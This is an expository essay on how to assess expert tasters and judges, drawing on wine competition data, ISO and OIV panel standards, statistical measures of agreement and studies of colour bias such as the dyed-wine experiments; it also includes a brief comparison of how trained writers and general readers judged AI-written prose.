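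### Separating the causes of a bad score

Because the index is a ratio, very different judges can have the same value. If one judge has a discrimination of 12 and an inconsistency of 4, and another has 0.75 and 0.25, both have an index of 3. The first judge uses the whole scale and varies a good deal between tastings. The second uses a narrow range very consistently, and might only need encouragement to spread the scores more widely. A competition organiser would want to know which problem a judge has.

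Cao and Stokes (2010), in *Evaluation of Wine Judge Performance through Three Characteristics*, estimated the bias, discrimination and variation of each judge at an American wine competition. Suppose four wines deserve 4, 5, 7 and 8 points. A judge with a bias of two points gives them 6, 7, 9 and 10, which ranks them correctly but scores them all too high. A judge with weak discrimination gives them 5.5, 5.8, 6.2 and 6.5. A judge with high variation gives scores that are about right on average but change from one tasting to the next. All three would disagree with their colleagues, and the estimates can show which characteristic is responsible. Cao and Stokes suggest using the results to train and choose judges.

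The organisers could correct a constant bias by subtracting two points from all of that judge's scores. They can't correct random variation this way. Averaging several tastings would reduce it, but a judge with many wines to taste has little time for repeats.

By contrast, the accreditation test that Hodgson and Cao proposed covers only the denominator of the CWS ratio, the consistency of awards to identical wines. The test allows for luck, but a judge who gave every wine a silver medal would not need luck to pass a test of this kind. Such a judge should be easy to spot in competition results, but one who gives silver to most wines and gold or bronze to a few obvious cases is harder to spot. An accreditation test could deal with both by also requiring judges to give different awards to wines that differ in some known way.

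### Accredited tasting panels

Like competitions, food and drink companies and testing laboratories use trained tasters. Their panels detect faults or measure how bitter or astringent a product is. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes standards for choosing panel members, known as assessors, and for checking their performance.

ISO's *Sensory analysis* (2022), a draft standard on selecting and training assessors, describes a panel as a "measuring instrument", much as Weiss and Shanteau describe an expert. A company that wants a descriptive panel of 12 may have to screen 70 or more people, and should choose at least 18 of them for training. The panel's performance therefore depends partly on selection as well as training, as musicians' fine pitch thresholds may. The draft also warns that employees' judgments change as they become more familiar with their company's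 products, and advises companies not to recruit people who are closely involved with the products under test. The final version, ISO's *Sensory analysis* (2023), applies to home and personal care products as well as food and drink.

A separate standard on measuring performance, ISO's *Sensory analysis* (2021), treats discrimination, repeatability and agreement as distinct indicators. Assessors discriminate if their scores show statistically significant differences between products, which analysis of variance tests with the same kind of ratio as the CWS index. A typical check might use two or three repeats of three or four samples, about the size of Ines's tasting. The samples should include at least two that the organisers expect to differ significantly. If the panel as a whole finds no difference in an attribute, ISO advises against using it to check individual members, because the products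 are probably alike in that respect.

Agreement means that an assessor's average scores for the products correlate with the panel's. ISO warns that with fewer than six samples, a correlation as high as 0.7 can arise by chance. Bias is a tendency to score above or below the true value, or the panel's average if the true value is unknown. In the second case, an assessor who is right when the rest of the panel is wrong will appear biased.

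The standard also describes panel drift, a change over time in the score that a panel gives to an unchanging reference product. Repeats within a single session can't reveal drift, because a panel that has slowly grown used to a bitter product may still score it consistently within that session. When ISO revised the standard in 2021, it removed the sections on reproducibility, meaning agreement between different panels or under different conditions. Laboratories now need a different method to check whether a panel would match one trained elsewhere.

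For wine, the *Review document on sensory analysis of wine* (2015) from the International Organisation of Vine and Wine (OIV) offers more specific suggestions. To check repeatability, it proposes hiding three identical samples in a series of at least six. To check discrimination, assessors take three triangle tests that compare sound wines with faulty ones, and two correct answers are enough to pass. That is a low standard, because someone who guessed every time would pass 26 per cent of the time. Requiring three correct answers would reduce this to about 4 per cent, but would also fail more assessors who can usually taste the fault. The screening exercise for new candidates is harder to pass by luck, because they put four samples in order of strength and a guesser would get the order right only one time in 24.

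The OIV experts also recommend hiding a test wine in every series. It can be a sound wine of average quality, or a wine to which the laboratory has added a substance that produces a known fault or characteristic. If an assessor responds wrongly to the test wine, the laboratory discards that assessor's other results from the session. An assessor who gives three wrong responses in a row has to retrain. The added substance serves the same purpose as the key in Hume's cask, but the laboratory puts it there deliberately and so knows the right answer before the tasting. The OIV experts want some panels to include people with experience of wine, but they warn that their knowledge can lead them to record what they think should be in a wine instead of what they perceive.

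EA's *Accreditation for sensory testing laboratories* (2022), guidance for Europe's national accreditation bodies, similarly recommends that laboratories judge assessors' competence by objective measures such as repeatability, reproducibility, discrimination and trueness (closeness to a known reference value). For example, they might change the concentration of an ingredient and see whether an assessor's responses change. Assessors who fall outside the acceptable limits must leave the panel until they have retrained, and a test that relies on one person's judgment can't be accredited.

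These requirements mostly concern what assessors can perceive. EA sets no specific requirements for tests of how much people like a product, and the OIV document excludes wine competitions. Accreditation can therefore provide good evidence that an assessor reliably detects a fault, but much less evidence that they can tell a good wine from a merely sound one. Laboratories can add a fault to a wine in measured doses, but they cannot increase its merit in the same way.

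*Enhancing Wine Sensory Evaluation* (2026), a report for the commission that oversees Vinho Verde, a wine region in northern Portugal, describes a recent attempt to improve a working panel. The commission brought the problem to a meeting where mathematicians work on questions from industry. The mathematicians analysed the scores from the commission's tasting laboratory and wrote a script that checks how far each taster departs from the panel's median and how well the taster repeats scores across tests. The median is a sensible reference point because one extreme score hardly affects it.

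Departure from the median measures agreement, and repeatability measures stability, but a taster could do well on both without discriminating between wines. Suppose the panel's median scores for four wines are 14, 15, 15 and 16. A taster who gives every wine 15 differs from the median by half a point on average and repeats every score exactly. Adding a known fault to one wine would expose this taster, whose score would stay at 15 while the others' scores fell.

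## When agreement among experts counts as evidence

Ines and four other graduates of her wine course taste ten wines separately, and all five rank the same wine first. The wine may be good and the graduates may be good judges, but they might also agree because one teacher taught them all to like oak, or because the other nine wines are bad. If they had disagreed, they might have been careless, or they might just have had different tastes.

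### How closely wine judges agree

Ashton's 2012 review found an average correlation of 0.34 between the scores of two wine judges rating the same wines, compared with 0.50 between one judge's repeated scores. Experts in some other fields agree much more closely. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (2009) cites correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. But economists and sports forecasters may agree partly because they often work from the same published figures.

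The most famous tasting in the research took place in Paris in 1976, when French judges compared French and Californian wines blind and preferred the Californian ones. Bodington (2025), in *Wine Stars & Bars*, calculated the correlations between judges for the ten white wines, which average 0.54 among the nine official judges, well above Ashton's figure. However, the judges reportedly discussed the wines while scoring them, and two judges' scores had a correlation of 1.00, to two decimal places. Two people tasting independently would be very unlikely to match so well, since the typical wine judge's scores have a correlation of only 0.50 with her own earlier scores.

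One bad wine also made agreement easier. It received 42 points in total, while the next lowest received 88 and the winner about 130. Bodington observes that even unskilled judges would agree with skilled ones if one of the glasses contained vinegar. Converting the scores to ranks reduces the influence of such a wine, because last place counts the same however bad the wine is. Bodington did this and calculated Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that is 1 when every judge puts the wines in the same order. For m judges,

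average correlation between pairs of judges = (m × W − 1) ÷ (m − 1)

Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings, was 0.43 for the nine judges and the two organisers, who had also scored the wines. This corresponds to an average correlation of 0.37 between any two people's rankings. The average correlation between their scores was 0.44.

A group of eight friends in Princeton, New Jersey, including the economists Orley Ashenfelter and Richard Quandt, collects such figures. Malkiel (2024), in *Tastings at Tea Time*, describes 244 blind tastings they have held since 1993, covering 1,708 wines. They typically rank eight wines at a time, without ties, and don't discuss them until everyone has finished. At a tasting of several vintages from one Bordeaux estate, W was 0.04. Eight people ranking wines at random would average 0.125, so the friends agreed slightly less than expected by chance.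 They agreed strongly at a champagne tasting, where W was 0.61, but one of the wines was a two-dollar Russian bottle that everyone considered undrinkable.

Malkiel reports that W was not significantly different from zero in virtually all of the tastings. But Quandt had earlier found statistically significant agreement in 49 per cent of 92 tastings, according to Ashton's review. Chance would produce about 5 per cent. Even if none of the later tastings had reached significance, the significant ones in Quandt's count would make up 18 per cent of all 244. The friends therefore probably agreed more often than Malkiel suggests, at least in the early years.

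Agreement within the group fell over time, which Malkiel takes as a sign that its members did not become better judges. They may instead have developed firmer tastes of their own, or started to choose wines that were closer in quality. Their sense of smell may also have declined, since most of them are now in their 80s and 90s. Malkiel also says that when the group ranked the same wines again several years later, every member's order changed. Some of the disagreement between members may therefore have come from each member's own inconsistency.

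Agreement between whole competitions is even lower. Hodgson (2009) examined more than 4,000 wines in *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions*. Of the 2,440 wines entered in more than three competitions, 47 per cent won at least one gold medal, but 84 per cent of those gold medallists received no award in at least one other competition. The average correlation between competitions was 0.11.

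Awarding medals at random could produce much the same medal counts. Suppose that each wine enters six competitions, and that each competition gives it a gold medal 10 per cent of the time and no award 30 per cent of the time, regardless of the wine. About 47 per cent of the wines would win at least one gold, and 85 per cent of those would get no award from at least one other competition. Hodgson analysed how many golds each wine received and found that winning at one competition was statistically independent of winning at another, which is consistent with random awards.

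### How instability limits agreement

Two judges can have the same taste and still disagree, because each is inconsistent. If r₁ and r₂ are the correlations between each judge's own repeated scores,

correlation between judges = correlation between their stable tastes × √(r₁ × r₂)

Suppose Ines has a colleague whose taste is identical to hers, so that their average scores over many tastings would match perfectly. If each has a stability of 0.50, their scores from a single tasting will correlate at only about 0.50. The limit for Ashton's average of 0.34 is therefore 0.50, not 1. Dividing 0.34 by 0.50 gives an underlying correlation of 0.68, so wine judges' tastes agree much more than their scores from a single tasting do.

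By the same figures, about 34 per cent of the variation in a typical judge's scores comes from preferences that judges share, 16 per cent from the judge's own stable taste, and 50 per cent from accident. On this estimate, accident causes about three times as much of the disagreement between judges as lasting differences in taste do.

These figures are rough because the averages for agreement and stability come from different sets of studies, with different judges and wines. If the judges in the studies of agreement had an average stability of 0.40, the underlying correlation would be 0.85; with an average of 0.70, it would be 0.49. The formula also assumes that one judge's accidental errors are unrelated to another's. Judges who taste wines in the same order may all overrate a refreshing one that follows several sweet ones, and their shared error would count as shared taste. The opposite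 error can also occur. A judge with a cold may score consistently throughout a flight but disagree with her colleagues, and the effect of the cold would count as a lasting difference in taste.

Only one wine study measured both agreement and stability. The correlation was 0.41 between judges and 0.73 between a judge's own repeated scores, so the correlation between judges was 0.56 after correcting for their inconsistency. These judges were much more stable than average but agreed only a little more than average, so a larger share of their disagreement must have come from real differences in taste. Those differences accounted for about 32 per cent of the variation in scores, and accident for 27 per cent.

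### What four judges gain

Averaging helps with both kinds of disagreement. The formula used earlier for combining repeated scores, known as the Spearman–Brown formula, also applies to different judges if r is the correlation between them. For four judges with an average correlation of 0.34,

4 × 0.34 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.34) = 0.67

The average scores of two such panels should therefore have a correlation of 0.67, about twice the figure for two single judges.

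Ines could also taste every wine four times and average her scores, but this would reduce only the accidental variation, not the effect of her personal taste. On the rough figures above, one judge's scores from a single tasting correlate at 0.58 with the preferences that judges share. Four tastings by the same judge would raise the correlation to 0.74, and an unlimited number would raise it to 0.82. Averaging the scores of four judges who each taste every wine once would also give 0.82.

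The gain depends on how much the judges disagree. If their scores had a correlation of 0.90 with one another, replacing a single judge with a panel of four would raise the correlation with their shared preferences only from 0.95 to 0.99. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* suggests that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile, because each additional expert adds little when they agree closely.

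If competition panels worked like this, their results should have agreed far more than Hodgson found. Two panels of four would produce a correlation of 0.11 only if the correlation between individual judges were about 0.03. The shortfall is probably due partly to the medals, which discard most of the detail in the scores, and partly to differences in standards between competitions. Producers may also enter a wine in more than three competitions only if they think it has a chance, so the wines compared may have been unusually similar in quality. Even if these explanations are right, a producer would still find it hard to know what a gold medal meant.

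### From agreement to expertise

Einhorn thought that expertise required agreement as well as stability. In his 1974 article, he argued that experts in the same field should organise the evidence in similar ways and give similar weight to each part of it. He illustrated this with pathologists. The requirement makes sense for them because if two pathologists reach opposite diagnoses from the same slide, at least one is wrong.

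People often turn Einhorn's requirement around and treat agreement as a sign of expertise. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Skilled judges would give similar verdicts.
2. These judges gave similar verdicts, and reached them independently.
3. Other explanations for the similarity are much less likely.
4. So these judges are probably skilled.

Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025), in *How wise is the crowd*, show when agreement is evidence that people are competent and their answers right. In their model, each person's estimates scatter around the right answer, narrowly for a competent person and widely for an incompetent one. So if a group's answers are close together, an observer who doesn't know the right answer can still infer that its members are probably competent. Those closest to the group's average are likely to be the most competent, and the golfers whose putts ended nearest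 to their group's average were indeed among the most accurate. In the simulations, agreement was always stronger evidence of accuracy than of competence, because an incompetent person can be right by luck.

A triangle test shows the same thing for a choice between options. Suppose a skilled taster picks the odd glass 80 per cent of the time, and a guesser picks each glass equally often. Three skilled tasters will all pick the same glass 51 per cent of the time, and three guessers 11 per cent. Now suppose an observer doesn't know which glass is odd and thinks a group of three is equally likely to be skilled or guessing. If all three pick the same glass, the probability that the group is skilled rises from 50 to 82 per cent.

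Suppose one glass is slightly fuller than the others, and people who can't taste a difference pick that one. Three such people will agree every time, more often than three skilled tasters. The model by Pfänder and colleagues requires that people be independent and have no common bias, and judges of taste often meet neither condition. In six experiments with a total of 1,197 British participants, people inferred accuracy and competence from agreement, but less so when the informants were systematically biased.

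*The Vice of Consensus and the Virtue of Consistency* (Weiss and Shanteau, 2004) rejects agreement as a test of expertise because people can agree on poor answers. Weiss and Shanteau prefer their CWS index, which doesn't penalize a lone expert for disagreeing with an ignorant majority, though it can also give a high score to a judge who is consistently wrong.

Skilled judges also probably wouldn't always agree. Solomon (2001), in *Consensus in Science*, argues that science has often made progress while scientists disagreed, so consensus has no special claim to rationality or truth. If competent scientists can differ for years about matters of fact, competent critics can surely differ about a novel. However, new evidence may end a long scientific disagreement, and critics can seldom expect evidence that decisive.

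### Agreement on a mistake

In 1967 the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman studied the Draw-a-Person test, in which a patient draws a human figure and a clinician examines it for signs of psychological problems. Clinicians largely agreed on what to look for, such as unusual emphasis on the eyes in drawings by suspicious patients. Research had not supported such signs. The Chapmans then showed students drawings paired with descriptions of the patients' problems, with no relationship between the drawings and the problems. The students reported many of the same signs as the clinicians.

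The clinicians had probably not copied one another's errors. People already associate eyes with watchfulness, so both clinicians and students expected to find the connection and believed they had seen it. Years of practice had not corrected the clinicians. The experiment also suggests checking experts' agreement by asking untrained people the same question. If they give the same answer, training isn't needed to explain why the experts agree.

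Experts can also agree because they have heard the same irrelevant story. Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron (2006) gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had judged to match about five years earlier. A colleague told each examiner that these were the prints the FBI had wrongly matched after the Madrid train bombings, but asked them to ignore this when judging. Three said their prints did not match, one could not decide, and one kept to the earlier verdict. The three who changed their verdict to "no match" had worked separately and on different prints, but the same false story had influenced them all.

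Wine judges who all see the same price, or know that the wines come from a famous region, are in a similar position. Keeping them in separate rooms would stop them from influencing one another, but they would all still have the same information.

The judges' confidence is little help in telling whether their shared verdict is right. Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One and When They Can Be Worse*, found that people's confidence in an answer depends on how many others give it, not on whether it is correct. When most people choose the wrong answer to a question, they are more confident than those who are right. Koriat also formed imaginary pairs of people and took the answer of whoever was more confident. This did better than the more accurate member of the pair on questions that most people got right, but it made the results worse on questions that most people got wrong. If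 a tasting panel talks until its most confident member prevails, it could therefore agree unanimously on a mistake that most people make.

### Whether experts agree because they were taught alike

The philosopher Boaz Miller proposed in 2013 that we can treat a consensus as based on knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation for it, and he gave three conditions for this. The people who agree should share basic standards and mean the same things by their words, so that their agreement is more than verbal. They should appear to have reached it from several different lines of evidence. They should also be socially diverse, which makes it less likely that a common interest or prejudice explains their agreement.

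Ines and her fellow graduates easily meet the requirement for shared standards, because their course taught them all what "balanced" means. But this makes it harder for them to meet the requirement for diversity, because the lessons that give tasters a common language may also give them common likes and dislikes. Different lines of evidence are also hard to find, since five tasters who all rely on the flavour of one bottle have only one kind of evidence. A record of how similar wines have aged might provide another.

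Comparing experts who trained in different places can help show whether their agreement counts as evidence. Grohmann, Joy and Peña (2018), in *Wine Quality and Sensory Assessments*, gave the same seven red wines to two Canadian panels, which each tasted them blind on two occasions. The 14 panellists in the Okanagan Valley, a wine region in British Columbia, were mainly winemakers and winery employees. Many of them had connections to a British system of wine qualifications. The eight panellists in Montreal, where experts tend to favour the French sommelier tradition, were sommeliers, teachers and wine journalists.

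The Okanagan panel gave the wines an average quality score of 14.5 out of 20, and the Montreal panel gave them 14.3. Grohmann and colleagues conclude that the experts generally agreed on quality. But similar averages show only that the two panels were similarly generous overall. To see whether they preferred the same wines, we have to compare the panels' scores for each wine.

| Wine | Okanagan | Montreal |
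|---|---|---|
| Spanish red blend | 13.2 | 15.0 |
| Okanagan Merlot | 15.5 | 14.3 |
| Okanagan Pinot Noir | 14.4 | 13.8 |
| Australian Shiraz | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| Californian red blend | 14.9 | 12.5 |
| Okanagan red blend | 13.8 | 14.3 |
| French Malbec blend | 14.5 | 15.2 |

The correlation between the two columns is −0.16, or about zero without the Californian wine, a sweet blend that many wine writers had criticised. With only seven wines, the true correlation could be anywhere from strongly negative to nearly 0.7. The panels may therefore have agreed more than these scores suggest, but the scores are not evidence that they did.

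The panels also differed in what they rewarded. In the Okanagan, each extra point for off-flavours, on a ten-point scale, went with a quality score about 0.7 points lower. In Montreal, off-flavours had almost no relationship with quality scores. An extra point for balance went with a quality score about one point higher in Montreal but only 0.4 points higher in the Okanagan. Winemakers routinely look for faults, and Grohmann and colleagues note that European tradition treats slight faults as part of some styles. The panels' training could explain these differences, but so could their occupations, their regions or the roughly six months between the tastings.

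An experimenter could learn more by comparing agreement within schools with agreement between them. If judges from the same school had an average correlation of 0.45 and judges from different schools had 0.40, their schooling would explain little of their agreement. If the second figure were 0.05, most of the agreement within a school would reflect that school's taste. The test can't rule out influences that reach every school, such as the worldwide prestige of Bordeaux.

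In *Beyond the medals* (2026), Dubois, Passebois-Ducros and colleagues used confidential records from a major wine competition to choose wines that had won gold, won nothing or been disqualified by the judges for serious flaws. They served these blind to 125 untrained consumers. According to an earlier conference version, *Do Wine awards reflect consumers' taste?*, each participant tasted three whites and three reds, with one wine of each colour from each category, and rated their quality, how much they liked them and what they would pay. The ratings did not reveal which wines had won medals, and the consumers either did not notice the flaws or did not mind them.

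The competition judges agreed on flaws that untrained drinkers did not penalise, so a reaction that everyone has to wine can't explain their agreement, whereas common associations could explain the agreement among the Chapmans' clinicians. Training or experience must have contributed something, unless people with unusual palates are more likely to become judges. It could have taught the judges either to detect the flaws or to object to flavours that anyone can detect, and Dubois and colleagues leave both possibilities open. A triangle test with sound and flawed versions of one wine would help to show which is right. If the consumers could pick out the flawed glass and enjoyed it anyway, the judges would have learned a dislike that the consumers had not.

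### Trained writers and general readers

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports a similar comparison with prose. The participants were 28 writers who had trained for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual American qualification in creative writing, and 516 general readers with a college education. Both groups compared short passages written by humans and by AI models, each imitating a well-known author, without being told which was which. They chose the passage that was closer to the author's style and the one that was better written.

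The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two readers would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.41 means they agree about 70 per cent of the time, and a kappa of 0.08 means 54 per cent. In one part of the study, the AI models worked from instructions and examples. In the other, the researchers had fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on each author's complete works.

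| Readers | Style, prompted AI | Quality, prompted AI | Style, fine-tuned AI | Quality, fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| General | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.12 |

The MFA-trained readers agreed far more closely in every case. When the AI had only been prompted, they strongly preferred the human passages, so they may have agreed simply because they all recognised AI prose and disliked it. After the AI was fine-tuned, however, they chose its passage for quality about 58 per cent of the time. If they had shared only this slight leaning towards AI and otherwise chosen at random, kappa would have been close to zero. It was 0.67, so they must have agreed about which passages were better in particular pairs.

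The 28 experts may agree because they learned to notice the same things, or because they learned to like the same things. All of them came from leading American writing programmes, and they also wrote the human passages, although nobody judged their own. The prompted AI's passages contained many clichés, which explained part of the experts' dislike of text that software could identify as AI-written. An expert might be tired of clichés after reading thousands of stories, or might avoid them because a teacher always crossed them out. To test these explanations, researchers could recruit writers trained in another tradition, and people who have read as much fiction but never taken a writing course.

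The general readers' low agreement is also hard to interpret. As a group, they preferred the prompted AI's prose for its quality, so they were not all choosing at random. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute their disagreement to diverse tastes. Some readers may also have been inconsistent, especially if they were reading quickly for pay. Showing each reader some of the same pairs again, with the passages in a different order, would help distinguish readers with settled but different tastes from those whose choices change.

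### Disagreement without fault

Hume thought some differences between good critics were blameless, and wine offers plenty of examples. Quandt, whom Malkiel quotes, points out that some drinkers dislike tannin, the substance that makes red wine feel dry in the mouth, while others don't mind it. Some care most about aroma. Tasters could have very different opinions of two excellent wines. UC Davis, summarizing Gawel and Godden's research, also notes that experts may weigh a wine's qualities differently.

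Even judges who perceive wine without error can have a low correlation if they weigh its qualities differently. Suppose that wines vary equally in fruit and tannin, and that the two are unrelated. Ines gives fruit a weight of 0.8 and tannin 0.6. Her colleague Marta gives fruit the same weight but dislikes tannin, so she gives it −0.6. If both measure each quality perfectly, the correlation between their verdicts is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.28, which is lower than Ashton's average for real wine judges. If each also had a stability of 0.50, the correlation would fall to 0.14.

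Cardebat and Livat (2016), in *Wine experts' rating*, attribute the lack of consensus among wine critics to differences in personal taste. They compare wine to other cultural goods, for which people look for a critic whose taste resembles their own. On this view, disagreement among critics can be useful, because a drinker who dislikes tannin can follow a critic who dislikes it too. But this works only if critics are consistent. Wine scores vary so much by accident that even a drinker who has found the right critic will often be misled by a single score.

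An experimenter can test whether a disagreement is of this blameless kind. If it is, Ines and Marta should agree about how much tannin each wine contains, even though they disagree about whether they like it. The experimenter could secretly add a little tannin to some of the glasses and repeat the tasting several times. Ines should consistently score the glasses with added tannin higher, and Marta should score them lower. If their scores don't depend on the added tannin, they don't have different tastes in tannin, and their disagreement must have some other cause.

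## Whether colour, labels and appearances sway expert judges

Ines and Marta can disagree about tannin without either being at fault, but they would have less excuse if both scored a wine higher because somebody had put a famous label on the bottle. Experimenters have tested whether such cues sway judges by changing the colour of wines, the names and prices on bottles, what listeners can see of a musician, and the author named on a text. The cues usually change some verdicts. It is harder to say when this is a failing, because some cues, such as a wine's colour, normally indicate something about its other qualities.

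### A white wine dyed red

In the popular version of the best-known experiment, 54 wine experts in Bordeaux tasted a white wine dyed red, called it "jammy" and didn't notice the trick. *Is Wine Fake?* (Alexander, 2022) quotes this version from the Guardian, and Gambero Rosso's *Visual cues can be deceptive* still called the tasters experts in 2024.

*The Color of Odors* (Morrot, Brochet and Dubourdieu, 2001) describes an experiment with 54 undergraduates at Bordeaux's faculty of oenology, the study of wine and winemaking. In the first session, each student compared a white Bordeaux with a red one and listed words for their smells, choosing from a supplied list or using their own words. For each word, the student marked which wine showed that smell more strongly. A week later, the students got their own lists back in alphabetical order, without the marks. They repeated the marking with two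 glasses of the white wine from the first session, one of which had been dyed red with a colouring made from grapes.

The students now mostly used the words they had given the real red wine, such as blackcurrant, cherry and pepper, to describe the dyed wine. They used words such as grapefruit, pear and butter for the undyed one. Nobody had asked them what colour the wine really was, or whether the two glasses held the same wine. The paper does not list "jammy" among the words.

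The paper does include experts, which may explain the confusion. Its first half analyses thousands of tasting notes by professionals, among them the American critic Robert Parker. A computer program grouped words that tended to occur together, and in all four collections of notes its first division was between red wines and white. The professionals mostly compared the smell of red wines to red or dark things, and that of white wines to yellow or pale ones. But wine writers can normally see what they are tasting, so their notes can't show whether the smell or the colour suggested the words. Brochet may have added to the confusion in *Tasting*, an account of his doctoral research, by writing that the students described the dyed wine "in their own words".

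The method exaggerates small effects because the students had to assign every word to one glass or the other. Suppose Ines has "blackcurrant" on her list but smells none in either glass. The red glass is the obvious guess. If she did this with all her red-wine words, the results would show a complete reversal, even though the colour had changed nothing she smelled. Alexander raises the same objection.

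The conclusion also requires that the dye itself have no smell. To check this, the researchers recruited 50 other people, who took 300 triangle tests with opaque glasses under red light and got 120 right. Guessing would give 100 on average, with a standard deviation of

√(300 × 1/3 × 2/3) ≈ 8.2

The result is therefore about 2.4 standard deviations above chance, and people who noticed no difference would do this well less than one time in 100. But Morrot and colleagues interpreted it as no significant difference. They added that nobody got more than four of their six tests right, but six tests per person are too few to reveal a slight ability.

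The difference was probably faint. People who detected it in one test out of ten and guessed in the rest would get 40 per cent right, as this group did. They also drank the wines, so they may have noticed a difference in taste or texture rather than smell. A difference this faint is unlikely to make a white wine smell of cherries, but the researchers should not have treated the two wines as identical.

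Twistel, Von Castell and Oberfeld-Twistel (2022), in *How to transform the odor of a white wine into a red*, later used ratings instead of a forced choice. Tasters rated the strength of various odours in a German white wine, the same wine dyed red, and a real red, using both ordinary glasses and black ones that hid the colour. They rated red-wine odours as stronger in the dyed wine than in the undyed wine, so the effect does not depend on forcing people to choose.

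Ratings can also show how large such an effect is. If tasters rated blackcurrant at 3 out of 10 in the plain white wine, 4 in the dyed one and 7 in the real red, the dye would account for a quarter of the difference between the white and the red. With a forced choice, every taster might give "blackcurrant" to the dyed wine, and the dye would seem to account for the whole difference.

When black glasses hid the colour, tasters still found some red-wine odours in the white wine, though weaker than in the red. Twistel and colleagues propose that a red colour directs attention to these odours. If so, the Bordeaux students may have noticed a real trace of blackcurrant that they would have ignored had the wine looked pale.

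### Experts who were fooled and still did better

In *The Nose Knows*, Parr, White and Heatherbell (2003) tested 29 people in New Zealand with a better claim to be experts, including winemakers, wine judges and critics. Each expert smelled a Chardonnay and a Pinot Noir and chose two words to describe each wine. They then rated 16 glasses on all four words by marking a line from "absent" to "extreme". Some glasses held the Chardonnay dyed red, and half of the 16 were opaque.

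The experts gave the dyed Chardonnay lower ratings on their white-wine words when they could see its colour than when they couldn't. The dye's smell can't explain this, because both kinds of glass held the same dyed wine. But even when the experts could see the red colour, they rated the wine higher on their white-wine words than on their red-wine words.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 23 social drinkers, who drank wine at least once a month but had no training. The drinkers' ratings of the dyed wine did not differ significantly between clear and opaque glasses. This does not establish that they resisted the colour better than the experts, because they had little accuracy for the colour to reduce. Their average ratings of the dyed wine on white-wine words and red-wine words were within 10 points of each other on the 100-point line. Parr and colleagues argue that the colour confused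 the drinkers too, but they based this on a comparison they made after seeing the results.

A test of resistance to cues can therefore favour people who perceive very little. Suppose Ines rates a white wine dyed red 70 for citrus and 20 for cherry in a black glass, then 55 and 30 in a clear one. Tom rates it 38 and 36 in both glasses. Tom's ratings don't change, but only Ines has noticed that it smells like a white wine. An experimenter has to measure discrimination as well, or Tom will look like the better judge.

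Training may make some colour tricks more effective. Parr and colleagues cite a 1963 experiment by Rose Marie Pangborn and colleagues, who added food colouring to dry white wines and asked tasters how sweet they were. The colour influenced experienced tasters more than inexperienced ones. In 2019 Qian Janice Wang and Charles Spence gave 168 people a white wine, a rosé, and the white wine dyed to match the rosé. People with tasting experience described the dyed wine much more like the rosé than like the undyed white. Tasters used red-fruit terms for both pink wines, especially when describing flavour.

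The tasters also liked the dyed wine less than either of the others, and found it harder to describe than the real rosé. Wright (2019), in *Fake rosé news*, treats this as a warning to producers that drinkers may dislike a wine whose colour and taste don't match. The finding also suggests that some tasters noticed something odd, even though they used words that suited the colour.

### Is colour a fair clue?

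Newspapers have often taken these experiments as evidence that wine experts lack real skill. The NZ Herald, for example, wrote that the rosé study calls into question whether wine snobs can tell one wine from another by taste and aroma. The opposing view is that experts have learned to use colour because it is normally a good guide to what is in the glass, and that they go wrong only when an experimenter makes it misleading.

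A calculation shows how much trust colour might deserve. Suppose that only one in 1,000 of the red-looking wines Ines meets is really a dyed white, and that when she can't see a wine her nose tells red from white correctly 70 per cent of the time. Morrot and colleagues found about this rate in their own tests. Now she meets a red-looking wine that smells white to her. Before she smelled it, the odds were 999 to 1 that it was red. The smell is 7/3 times as likely to come from a white wine, so the odds are now

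999 × 3/7 ≈ 428 to 1

in favour of red. If her nose were right 99 per cent of the time, the odds would still be about 10 to 1. Ines should therefore conclude that the wine is red, and in almost any restaurant she would be correct.

This defends her conclusion about what the wine is, but the students in Bordeaux had to report which glass smelled more strongly of blackcurrant. A taster who is asked what a wine smells of, and instead reports what it probably smells of, has made a mistake even if her inference is reasonable. She may also be unable to tell that she is doing it. This would matter much more in a laboratory looking for faults than at dinner.

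The defence also assumes that colour predicts smells, not just the words people use for them. Nguyen and Durner (2024), in *Sensory Evaluation of Wine Aroma*, tested this without dye. A panel of experts rated the aromas of 48 red and white wines, first in black glasses and then in clear ones. In the black glasses, they found aromas supposedly typical of white wine in the reds, and aromas supposedly typical of red wine in the whites. When they could see the colour, their ratings for citrus and green fruit generally rose for the white wines and fell for the reds, while ratings for red fruit, dark fruit and oak moved the other way. Colour therefore affects experts' reports even when it is the wine's own. Because the clear glasses always came second, tasting the wines again may explain some of the change, but it would hardly explain why the ratings for red and white wines moved in opposite directions.

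Other results suggest that the connection between a wine's colour and its smell is partly real. When a trained panel described 18 wines by smell, they still compared the whites to yellow or orange things and the reds to dark ones. Alexander cites a test by Pineau and colleagues (2010), in *Olfactory specificity of red- and black-berry fruit aromas in red wines*, in which tasters who didn't know the wines' colour ranked the berry aromas much better than chance. The same researchers found that experts detected and rated berry aromas in red wines differently when they could see the wine. But tasters may guess the colour from the smell and then choose words to match. When Nguyen and Durner served experts three oaked Chardonnays in black glasses, the experts rated them high for red and dark fruit, apparently because they associated oak with red wine.

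Researchers could test how much colour helps experts by measuring the compounds responsible for an aroma in ordinary, undyed wines. If experts' ratings came closer to the measurements when they could see the wine, colour would be helping them perceive the aroma. If the ratings came closer only to what textbooks lead them to expect, the experts would just be agreeing with the textbooks. Existing experiments don't settle which is true, but they fall well short of showing that experts have no real skill. Parr's experts were misled by a dye chosen for that purpose, yet they still recognised the smell of a white wine better than other people did.

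### Famous names and high prices

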